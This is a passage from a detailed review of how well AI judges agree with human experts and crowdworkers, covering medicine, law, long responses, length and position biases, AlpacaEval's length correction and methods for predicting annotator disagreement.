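According to the paper's abstract, judges and physicians generally agreed on the best system. But GPT-5.5 and the jury must each have disagreed with physicians about the best system on at least one dimension. Physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on all five, and a judge that did the same would share at least 15 pairwise orderings with them. GPT-5.5 and the jury each shared fewer than 15.

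Much of GPT-5.5's disagreement probably comes from favouring its own answers, which physicians ranked last on every dimension. Ranking its own answers first instead of last would reverse three orderings per dimension, or 15 in all, and GPT-5.5 reversed 18. A preference for longer answers doesn't explain this, because GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

Feng and colleagues also call the judges overconfident, because their margins between systems were wider than the physicians'. The set-up encouraged wider margins, since the judges' prompt reserved ties for answers that were "genuinely indistinguishable", while physicians rated Gemini and Claude about equally accurate in 45% of comparisons. A single judge also produces wider margins than a divided group. If 70% of physicians prefer one system's answer on every question, their margin is 40 points, but a judge that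 always sides with the majority has a margin of 100 points.

These results can't be compared with GPT-4's 64% in dietetics, because the study doesn't report how often a judge and a physician chose the same answer. The ratings are public, so others could calculate that rate, but they would also need a stricter measure of agreement between physicians. The paper reports 74% to 77% agreement, counting two ratings as agreeing if they are within one step on a five-point scale. Weighted kappas were only 0.23 to 0.38 on four dimensions and 0.09 for ease of checking.

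The physicians' ranking deserves some caution. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the participants, although none of the researchers work there. It contacted 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% of them completed the evaluation. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also ranked its answers first, but by smaller margins on most dimensions.

Reviews of AI judges in medicine report more favourable results, mainly because they include simpler tasks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement between judges and physicians of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work, such as extracting facts from records, and 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports. On complex reasoning, judges agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with each other, but that may only mean that physicians disagree a lot on such tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge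 in Healthcare*, which covers 134 studies, also found moderate to strong agreement in many settings, though it varied widely by task, scoring criteria and model.

An overall agreement figure can hide these differences. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria, and combining judges helped little. The paper recommends checking a judge against physicians separately on each criterion.

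### Law and science

Studies in law mostly test grading or classification, so they say less about preference comparisons. The results vary with the task.

In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 passed the alternative annotator test with a winning rate of 0.67, so each beat two of the three legal experts. *AppellateGen* (2026) had four legal experts check an AI judge's assessments of 50 computer-written appeal rulings. The AI judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.77 for verdict consistency but at 0.45 for factual consistency. The kappa on whether the ruling predicted a reversal was 0.45, which is moderate, though the paper calls it substantial.

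Two other studies found worse results. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) compared open models with one legal expert on whether extracts from human-rights cases justified the outcome. Agreement was at best fair in most settings (kappas of 0.2 to 0.4), and these estimates are uncertain because the study used 30 documents. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and had a model grade the answers. Its grades differed substantially from the human assessments. The human assessors warned that a model's ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

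Frontier models did better at identifying legal philosophies. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether the opinion followed the text of a law or its purpose. For each question, they chose one philosophy, its rival, or "hard to say". Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, agreed with individual annotators about as often.

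This is a labelling task, not a preference comparison. The models had to identify the reasoning in an opinion, and the evidence for that is in the text. The annotators were also students and recent graduates, not practising lawyers.

The models did, however, seem to detect hard cases. All ten chose "hard to say" more often when two annotators outvoted the third than when all three agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers. By contrast, the unnamed judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref named a winner as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Having an explicit option to express doubt may have helped the ten models, and ambiguity may also be easier to detect in a legal opinion than in a pair of good responses.

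*SciArena* (2025) provides 2,000 pairs of answers to questions about the scientific literature, with scientists' votes as the reference. It has 500 pairs from each of four disciplines, balanced so that each side wins half the time. It leaves out tied votes, so it can test whether a judge picks the scientists' winner but not whether the judge recognises when two answers are equally good.

### Judging an answer to a problem the judge can't solve

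A judge comparing two technical answers will tend to mark the wrong one right and the right one wrong if it would make the same mistake itself. If it can't work out any answer, it has to rely on features such as fluency, detail and a confident tone.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that judges struggled on questions they couldn't answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people was high. Giving them a correct answer written by a person helped considerably. With good reference answers, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, agreed with human annotators more often than the much stronger GPT-4o did with machine-written ones.

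*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied the problem in mathematics, where the right answer is known. Open models classified each pair of worked solutions as both right, both wrong, only the first right, or only the second right. The table gives the accuracy of two of the best judges.

| Problems | Llama 3.1 70B, all pairs | Llama 3.1 70B, exactly one right | Qwen 2.5 14B, all pairs | Qwen 2.5 14B, exactly one right |
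|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 90% | 78% | 89% | 77% |
| Multiple-choice quantitative problems | 74% | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| Competition problems | 61% | 72% | 62% | 80% |

Stephan and colleagues conclude that difficult problems are difficult to judge. The judges' accuracy does fall with difficulty across all pairs combined, but it doesn't fall steadily for pairs with exactly one right answer, which are the closest to a preference comparison. Much of the overall decline probably comes from pairs with two wrong answers, which the judges found hardest to recognise.

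Better evidence for the mechanism is that the judges' accuracy depended on which model gave the right answer. The judges usually chose correctly when only the model that was better at the task was right, and Llama's accuracy sometimes approached 100%. When only the weaker model was right, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%.

Stephan and colleagues think that stronger models write more convincingly and so mislead the judge. They support this by showing that simple features of the language, such as sequences of parts of speech, could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts. Shared mistakes could also produce the pattern. When a strong model gets a problem wrong, the judge often will too, and it may then accept the model's answer because it reached the same one. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that a judge is least reliable when the right answer comes from an unimpressive source.

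A judge may also lack information that an expert would have. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges that saw only a system's output with judges that also saw the source material. On one benchmark, the most capable judge without the source scored 0.217 on F1, which combines the share of real defects a judge finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336. On another benchmark, where guessing scores 0.5, the best judge without the source scored 0.587 and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. A more capable judge is therefore a poor substitute for access to the facts, which experts often already know.

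But a judge that has the facts and can reason from them may still not do so. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three recent models read cases in which a system had denied a request, each with an explanation of the denial, and rated whether the explanation's reasons were true. They gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, but their ratings were only weakly related to the results of an exact check of the reasons. Their AUROC, the chance of rating a random faithful explanation above a random unfaithful one, was 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing.

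The same prompt asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8 27B reached only 0.67. The first two models could evidently work through the case, but didn't do so when asked a general question about correctness. GPT-4 similarly failed on the bookshop bill, though it could solve the problem when given the question alone. Some errors that look like missing knowledge may therefore come from the wording of the prompt.

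### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled every pair, so the two annotator pools can be compared directly. Jha (2026), an independent researcher, used these labels in the preprint *Whose Gold?* to study how much a judge's score depends on which annotators the dataset's creators hired.

The two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, though Jha quotes the paper behind the dataset (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) as assuming no variability among annotators within a group. When two annotators disagree, there is no majority, so the group's label depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Jha avoided this by keeping only the 2,885 of 10,461 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. A second comparison used MT-Bench, where both the benchmark's creators and recruited experts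 had voted.

| Dataset | Groups compared | Pairs with both groups unanimous | Different labels | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Experts and crowdworkers | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| MT-Bench | Creators and recruited experts | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% |

On 14.4% of the MultiPref pairs, one group called a tie while the other named a winner. These are also the easier pairs. Across all 10,461 pairs, experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

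Two pairs of people from the same annotator pool would also disagree, although Jha presents these figures as disagreement between pools. Suppose experts and crowdworkers have identical preferences, with 80% of each group preferring response A. Two annotators from either group will both choose A 64% of the time and both choose B 4% of the time. When both pairs of annotators are unanimous, they will choose opposite winners 11% of the time, which is more than the 9.2% in MultiPref.

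MultiPref's labels could settle how much it matters whether annotators are experts or crowdworkers, though Jha doesn't report the test. When two experts and two crowdworkers split two against two, they can divide in three ways, and only one puts the experts against the crowdworkers. If being an expert made no difference, about a third of these splits would be experts against crowdworkers. A larger share would show that the groups differ.

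The differences also largely disappear when judgments are averaged. In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order. Jha warns that this result depends on the small number of models, and estimates that changing the annotator pool would change at least one model's rank 28% of the time with six models and 86% of the time with ten.

### Which group the judges match

Jha then had three open models judge 2,500 MultiPref pairs each, with the responses in both orders. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers' label than with the experts'. The agreement figures cover only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

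| Judge | Pairs | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Crowdworkers' lead | Verdicts reversed by swapping the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1,383 | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 1,884 | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 24.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1,904 | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 23.7% |

This is better evidence that the pools differ, because a judge should agree equally often with groups that are interchangeable. But the leads are only 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points on Jha's main measure, which was chosen in advance and uses all the pairs. For two of the judges, the uncertainty range on that measure includes zero.

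Experts may have split more often than crowdworkers, which would make their combined label noisier and harder to match, but this probably explains only a small part of the lead. Experts were unanimous on 49.9% of pairs, and both groups were unanimous on 27.6%. Unless the pairs that were easy for one group tended to be hard for the other, crowdworkers were unanimous on at most about 55%.

Jha has not established why the judges lean toward the crowd. Jha withdrew an early idea that the judges' inconsistency was hiding part of this lean. If it were, the most consistent judge should have leaned furthest, but it leaned least. Another possible explanation is that developers train these models on crowdworkers' preferences, much as Szymanski and colleagues suggested for GPT-4, but Jha couldn't check this without knowing what the training data contained.

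The judges were all fairly small, so the size of the lean may be different in frontier models. GPT-4 also agreed more closely with lay users than with experts in dietetics and mental health, but that result comes from only 50 pairs and an older model. Still, a judge's agreement rate can shift by several points with the choice of annotators, and many reports give such rates without identifying the annotators.

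### Position, output format and the gap between models

In Jha's study, swapping the order of the two responses changed more verdicts than switching annotator groups did. The swap reversed the AI judges' choices on 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the judge, while the two annotator groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. Those pairs are easier, which exaggerates the contrast, but even the highest estimate of the groups' disagreement across all pairs (29.8%) is well below the least consistent judge's reversal rate of 44.6%.

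The judge's output format also affected its verdicts. Jha ran one judge twice on the same 500 pairs, with the same prompt and settings. The judge wrote its verdict in JSON in one run and wrote only the verdict's code in the other. The two runs agreed on 47.2% of pairs. Between them, 146 verdicts moved from the first response to the second, and 3 moved the other way.

To find the cause, Jha supplied the structured text in advance and took the model's most likely next word as its verdict. This reproduced 94.6% of the original structured verdicts, so the surrounding text caused most of the change. A tester who switches formats partway through a study could easily mistake the resulting change for a difference between judges or between annotators.

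Jha also found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed about as often when the two models that wrote the responses were close in quality as when they were far apart. The groups gave different labels on 48.1% of pairs from the most closely matched models, 50.3% of those in the middle and 51.4% of those from the most unequal models. On MT-Bench, by contrast, GPT-4's agreement with people rose steeply as the quality gap between models grew.

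These rates are about twice the 23.6% for unanimous pairs, so they must come from a larger set that includes pairs on which a group was split. Their average, 49.9%, is close to the 49.8% Jha reports for all pairs under one tie-breaking rule. If that rule produced these rates, many of the differences reflect the rule rather than the annotators' preferences, and they could hide a real relationship with the gap between models. Repeating the analysis on the 2,885 unanimous pairs would avoid this problem.

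## Long responses: LongJudgeBench

An AI judge could disagree with people because both responses are so long that it misses things in them, or because it favors one response for being longer. LongJudgeBench, which Chen and colleagues released in June 2026, mostly concerns the first problem. It contains 1,944 judging tasks from six datasets, with texts that average about 9,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 194 in MT-Bench and 446 in JudgeBench.

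One of the six datasets is the sample of creative-writing pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. The table describes the other five.

| Dataset | What the judge does | Average length in tokens | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Scores 200 Chinese research reports | 18,013 | Average of three experts |
| RealDeepResearch | Scores 640 Chinese and English reports on structure, presentation and bias | 10,131 | Average of two annotators, plus a third if they differ widely |
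| SurGE | Ranks four surveys of the same computer-science topic, once for structure and once for content | 28,758 | Rankings by two doctoral researchers |
| VerifyBench | Decides whether a model's final answer is correct | 3,053 | Labels from at least two annotators |
| MA | Picks the medical review with more insight | 4,764 | Average of eight graduate students |

Chen and colleagues describe all these references as expert judgments, but that overstates the graduate students' expertise. Text lengths vary widely around the averages. Half of the VerifyBench texts have fewer than 1,700 tokens, while one DeepResearch Bench report has about 158,000.

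### Why guessing doesn't score 50%

Chen and colleagues turn scores and rankings into pairs to compare them with preference labels. For example, the four reports on each DeepResearch Bench question form six pairs. The judge gets a pair right only if its label matches the reference exactly, including ties.

This rule penalizes judges that score reports one at a time, because they often give two reports the same score. Averaged human scores are rarely equal, so a tie nearly always counts as an error. If a judge ties 30% of the pairs and guesses on the rest, it will score about 35%. A task also counts as an error if the judge couldn't complete it, either because the text was too long for the model or because the model refused to score it, as happened with some reports on criminal law. The paper compares its overall average of 56% with a chance rate of 50%, but chance is lower on the tasks where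 judges score reports one at a time.

On RealDeepResearch, the judges got only 35% to 51% of pairs right without any help, yet every judge's scores correlated positively with the human scores (rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.35). GPT-4o-mini had the lowest accuracy and the highest correlation. It probably gave many reports the same score and ordered the rest fairly well.

Equal scores also counted as errors in a second benchmark, *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), which mostly tests whether models can find the best of four long responses. This lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 75% when it chose the best response directly to 53% when it scored each one separately. Most of the benchmark's labels come from other models, so neither figure measures agreement with people.

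The correlations in LongJudgeBench also need some caution, because they don't always fit the accuracy figures. Qwen3 32B, with a rubric and its reasoning mode off, got 70% of DeepResearch Bench pairs right. The paper reports a Kendall's tau of 0.31 for it, but 70% accuracy implies at least 0.41 unless the judge and the experts tied on many of the same pairs.

### Results by task

Without a rubric or a reference text, average accuracy on the five datasets ranged from 37% for GPT-4o-mini to 61% for GLM-5.1. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-Max scored 58% to 60%. GPT-5.2 scored only 45%, although it was the best at checking answers. These averages count the two SurGE rankings as separate tasks, so 41 survey topics make up a third of each judge's average.

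The next table averages accuracy on each task over the eight judges, counting Qwen3 32B with and without its reasoning mode as two.

| Task | No help | With a rubric | With a reference text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| RealDeepResearch | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| SurGE, structure | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| SurGE, content | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| VerifyBench | 55% | 55% | 82% |
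| MA | 52% | 48% | 50% |

A rubric helped most on DeepResearch Bench, where it raised GPT-5.2 from 47% to 71% and GPT-4o-mini from 38% to 69%. All eight judges scored between 69% and 72% with the rubric. The experts agreed with one another 68% of the time, but the judges only had to match the experts' average, which is easier. Part of the gain may come from fewer ties, because combining several weighted criteria gives finer scores. But the judges also ordered the reports better, as their average rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.37 to 0.49.

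On SurGE, a rubric for structure improved seven of the eight judges' rankings, but a rubric for content worsened all eight judges' rankings of the same surveys. GPT-5.2 rose from 42% to 72% on structure and fell from 33% to 20% on content. Ties can't explain that fall, because its content rankings with the rubric were negatively correlated with the experts' (a rank correlation of −0.34). Chen and colleagues don't explain why the content rubric made rankings worse. The reason may be that structure is easier to describe in a list of criteria than factual accuracy and depth are, but they don't test this.

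Combining a rubric with a reference could make a judge less accurate than using either alone. Qwen3-Max got 80% of the structure pairs right with a rubric, 82% with a reference and 50% with both. The four surveys on a topic already total about 115,000 tokens, so the combined prompt may have been too long for some models to process.

References raise the average across these tasks from 53% to 59%, while rubrics raise it to 55%. Most of the gain from references comes from VerifyBench, where the human label records whether a response matches the reference answer, so a judge that sees that answer only has to compare the two. Without VerifyBench, references raise the average by about two points and rubrics by about three. The VerifyBench result fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that correct answers help judges, but it concerns correctness and is weak evidence about preference.

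Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results on MA to the specialist knowledge that medical reviews require. Small differences between the reviews may explain them just as well. In 60 of the 90 comparisons, the same writing system produced both reviews and only its search method differed. The eight students' average determines the winner even if they only slightly prefer one review. GPT-5.2 reversed its choice on 56% of the pairs when the reviews swapped places, which pulls its accuracy toward 50%. With 90 comparisons, an average accuracy of 52% is consistent with guessing.

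### Does length itself make judging harder?

LongJudgeBench can't be used to directly measure how length affects judges' accuracy, because its longer texts also come from different tasks. DeepResearch Bench reports are about six times as long as VerifyBench solutions, but the judges' unaided accuracy was the same on both.

Chen and colleagues tried to control for this by splitting each dataset into quarters according to length and testing four of the stronger judges on each quarter. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. It peaked in the second quarter on DeepResearch Bench and showed no clear pattern on MA. They conclude that the effect of length depends on the dataset.

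Even within a dataset, though, longer pairs differ from shorter ones in more than length. This is clearest in SurGE, where the shortest pairs average 12,800 tokens and mostly compare a human-written survey with one from a simple automatic baseline. The longest pairs average 44,700 tokens and compare surveys from two elaborate automatic systems. The second comparison is probably harder at any length, so accuracy would fall from the shortest quarter to the longest even if length had no effect. On VerifyBench, models may write longer solutions to harder problems.

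A proper test would keep the task the same and change only the length. Huang and colleagues came close to this by hiding errors in texts of different lengths:

1. They chose 100 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 write eight responses to each, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long.
2. They made two copies of each response. One received a false or harmful passage, and the other received a true or harmless passage of the same kind in the same place.
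3. They checked whether a model preferred the sound copy, and repeated this with the passage in different places.

This produced 7,200 pairs. The 2024 version of GPT-4o was fairly accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally declined as responses got longer. It also missed more errors in the middle of a response than near the beginning or end. A small Skywork reward model, which outputs only a score, lost less accuracy as length increased and did best on errors near the end.

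This is good evidence that length alone can cause a judge to miss things, at least for one older model, but it doesn't show that the judge would disagree with people more often. Human annotators reading 8,000 tokens may miss the same false sentence, and the researchers didn't test any annotators. The total of 7,200 pairs is also consistent with one error per pair. If so, the error makes up a smaller part of a longer response, and someone comparing the two copies as wholes could reasonably care less about it.

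People's judgments also vary with length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants decided whether a model's answers were correct. They did best with medium-length answers, recognising 81% of the correct ones. On wrong answers, their estimated accuracy ranged from 25% to 54%, depending on length. An AI judge could therefore agree less with human labels on long responses because those labels are less reliable.

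### When one response is longer than the other

Early tests showed that GPT-4 usually chose the longer of two responses. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to creative prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, and almost always picked the longer answer when the difference in length was large. The paper notes that this doesn't prove a bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

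A judge's preference for length should be compared with that of people. If people choose the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs and the judge chooses it in 75, the judge must disagree with people on at least 15 pairs. If both choose it in 60, the judge doesn't favor length more than people do, although it may still choose the longer response in different pairs.

Compared with human annotators, a judge can favor longer responses too little. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of judges in several languages, found that models chose the longer response about 60% of the time when it had 40 to 100 more words, and that people chose it slightly more often. Both groups' preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. These are averages, and individual annotators often differ in how much detail they want.

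### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A judge's preference for length is a bigger problem once developers know about it, because they can raise a model's score by making its answers longer. This happened with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. Its creators had not controlled for length because their data showed a similar preference among people.

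In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how easily a model could exploit this. The baseline, itself a version of GPT-4 Turbo, wins 50% of comparisons against its own answers. Telling it to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, while asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit this formula to the judge's verdicts:

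P(model beats baseline) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

The logistic function is the one in the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in strength into a probability.

- θₘ − θ_b is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline.
- d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight that length receives for this pair of models. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less.
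- γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b allows the gap between the models to vary with it.

Setting d to zero removes the length term, and averaging the resulting probabilities over all instructions gives the corrected win rate. If two models are equally strong and φ is 1, the model whose answers are longer by one standard deviation wins 68% of the time, rising to 72% at two standard deviations. The corrected win rate is 50% in both cases.

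After the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes increased from 0.94 to 0.98.

Removing the effect of length brought the two rankings closer, which suggests that GPT-4 Turbo valued length more than the voters did. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.07), and because it compares rankings of whole models, it doesn't show which of the 805 verdicts a person would have reversed.

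The correction also depends on treating length as separate from quality. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes work arguing that longer responses win mainly because they contain more information. On that view, readers want part of what the formula removes. The same work proposes comparing responses of similar length instead of adjusting the result afterwards, which avoids estimating an effect that may appear in little of the data.

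*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises the related objection that estimating how length affects a model's win rate requires both short and long answers from that model. If the model always gives long answers, the formula has to extrapolate, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. Prompting the model for shorter and longer answers would provide the missing data.

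### How much recent judges favour longer responses

Recent measurements of length bias disagree. Norman and colleagues found almost none in their 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most 0.010. They suggest that testers using standard pairwise prompts no longer need to give length bias much attention, but caution that they used one prompt and switched off the reasoning mode of several models.

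The paper doesn't report the same correlation for the human votes, so the result can't show whether the judges match people. If the experts tended to prefer longer answers on MT-Bench, a judge without that tendency would differ from them.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether five models favor longer responses when acting as judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 responses to nearly three times their length without adding facts, so the intended verdict between each original and its expansion was a tie. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one.

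| Judge | Lean toward the padded response |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the padding. With only 50 pairs, the two negative scores could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that Claude prefers brevity is weak. In another 25 pairs, all five models preferred a complete answer to a cut-off copy at least 88% of the time. This suggests they could recognise when extra length was useful, though a judge that always chose the longer text would also pass that test.

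Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 also appear in Norman and colleagues' study, with correlations of 0.0025 and 0.0011. The two results are compatible, because ordinary responses differ in many ways besides length. A judge may favour the longer response when the two are otherwise similar, and decide on other differences when they are not. Length would then mostly affect near-ties.

Soumik didn't ask people about the padded pairs, and some readers might like the expanded versions. The paper does compare judges with people on formatting. On 30 pairs with the same content, two annotators preferred the version with headings and lists 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. A similar check on length would show how much of the +0.44 differs from human preferences.

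*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared preference models with people on edited responses, using the majority of three human judgments per pair. It found that the models overvalued length, as well as structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery. But in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), only three of four judges favoured longer responses, and the exception was a Skywork model.

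Some reward models do worse when the better answer is longer. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), five reward models chose between correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school math problems. Four were less accurate when the correct solution was the verbose one. For AllenAI's 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 81% to 56%. The fifth, an older model, DeBERTa, rose from 50% to 84%. Correcting every judge for a preference for long answers would worsen the other four's bias against them.

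Judges of images and speech show the preference for longer responses more clearly. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging responses to images were swayed more by a wordier version with the same meaning than by the order of the responses. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that when people rated two spoken responses as tied, but one transcript was at least five tokens longer, every model preferred the longer response. The judges' overall rankings still correlated with the human ones at above 0.9, because ties made up only about 20% of the data and the preference for length didn't favour particular systems.

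## Predicting a disagreement before the pair is labelled

Some systems divide labelling between people and an AI judge, using a router to decide who labels each pair. The router has to recognise the pairs that the judge will get wrong before anyone has labelled them. Research that might help has tried to predict three different things:

1. whether people will split;
2. which response the judge will pick;
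3. whether the judge's label will differ from the human reference.

A router needs the third, and neither of the others can stand in for it. If a share p of people prefer response A and the judge picks A with probability q, then, leaving out ties, the judge differs from a randomly chosen person with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

| Share of people who prefer A | Judge's pick | Chance that the judge differs from one person |
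|---|---|---|
| 95% | A | 5% |
| 95% | B | 95% |
| 50% | A | 50% |
| 50% | B | 50% |

Predicting only whether annotators will split can't distinguish the first row from the second, where a human label would help most, and predicting only the judge's verdict can't distinguish the first row from the third. In the last two rows, a human label adds little because a second person would disagree with the first as often as the judge does.

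Researchers usually score these predictors by AUROC, the chance that a random disagreement is ranked above a random agreement (0.5 is guessing). When the human reference is a single vote, even a perfect predictor of people's preferences falls well short of 1. Suppose people split 90 to 10 on half of the pairs and 50 to 50 on the rest, and the judge never picks a response that most people reject. The judge will disagree with a single voter on 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. A predictor that separated the two groups perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.74, because disagreements within each group depend on who happened to vote.

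### Whether people will split

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could pick out split pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, so they treated a small gap between the scores as the sign of a split. They compared this method with models that predict a distribution of opinions about each response.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
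|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70B, one score | 0.400 | – |
| Skywork 27B, one score | 0.494 | – |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Regression on combined ratings | – | 0.488 |
| Regression on every rating | – | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, earlier training method | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 0.615 | 0.582 |
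| Distribution over five ratings | – | 0.648 |

The one-score models did no better than guessing, and Nemotron did clearly worse, with an AUROC of 0.40. Split pairs tended to have larger gaps than the others, so treating a large gap as the sign of disagreement would have given 0.60, about as good as the best model's 0.615 on MultiPref. If the positive cases were the 74 test pairs with significant votes on both sides, each figure is uncertain by about 0.07 either way.

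Near-ties probably explain the reversal. Nemotron's average gap was 7.3 on pairs with an agreed winner and 3.5 on agreed ties, so a small gap mostly identifies pairs on which people have no preference. The paper's claimed 0.16 improvement in AUROC is also measured from baselines below 0.5, the score for random guessing. The best models scored 0.12 and 0.15 above 0.5.

The mean-and-variance model gives each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which represents how much annotators differ about it. The difference between two responses' scores then follows a normal distribution:

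r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The correlation ρ accounts for annotators rating similar responses alike. During training, it equals a constant times the share of annotators who called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. This gives a probability for each label, and training fits these probabilities to the shares of annotators who chose each label.

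When two responses have uncorrelated scores with equal means, the model's prediction depends on the standard deviations. If both are 0.3, it predicts that 76% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If both are 1.5, it predicts that 19% will call a tie, 24% will significantly prefer one response, and another 24% will significantly prefer the other. A model that gives each response a single score would assign both pairs a gap of zero, even though the first is a near-tie and the second is a split pair.

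To find splits, the researchers computed

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

and treated the lowest values as the likeliest splits, after tuning the weight λ on 500 other pairs. The extra output cost nothing in accuracy. On MultiPref, the model picked the annotators' preferred response 66.4% of the time, against 66.3% for the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels.

The model with the highest AUROC predicts how likely annotators are to give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It predicts disagreement by multiplying the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5, a product that is high only if the model gives both ratings a substantial probability. Training the model requires data in which people rated responses one at a time, which MultiPref doesn't have.

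These are weak predictors. With an AUROC of 0.615, flagging 100 of the 500 MultiPref test pairs would catch about 23 of the 74 splits, compared with about 15 if the 100 were picked at random. This estimate assumes that the scores of split and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width.

Zhang and colleagues also used the five-rating model to rank WildBench prompts by predicted disagreement, averaged over five chatbots' responses. They checked the 50 highest-ranked prompts for refusals and underspecified requests. Because they didn't read a comparison group of lower-ranked prompts, the number of divisive prompts they found doesn't show how much better than chance the ranking was.

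A judge's own comparisons may also help predict where people will disagree with one another. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people agreed more often on pairs of arguments that the judge's earlier verdicts had ranked far apart. The judge had to compare many pairs to produce those rankings, so applying this method to a new pair takes a lot of computation.

### What the judge will say

The judge's verdict is much easier to predict. Wedgwood and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, to try to predict the verdicts of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on a fifth of their pairs. A small OpenAI model turned each prompt and response into 1,536 numbers.

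The unsupervised methods reduced the difference between the two responses' embeddings to 32 features. Two of the three methods chose these features without using any verdicts, and the third used verdicts only to select 32 features from a larger set. A simple regression on the features reached AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.67. The supervised methods used a small neural network that learned its features from the judge's verdicts, and they reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84.

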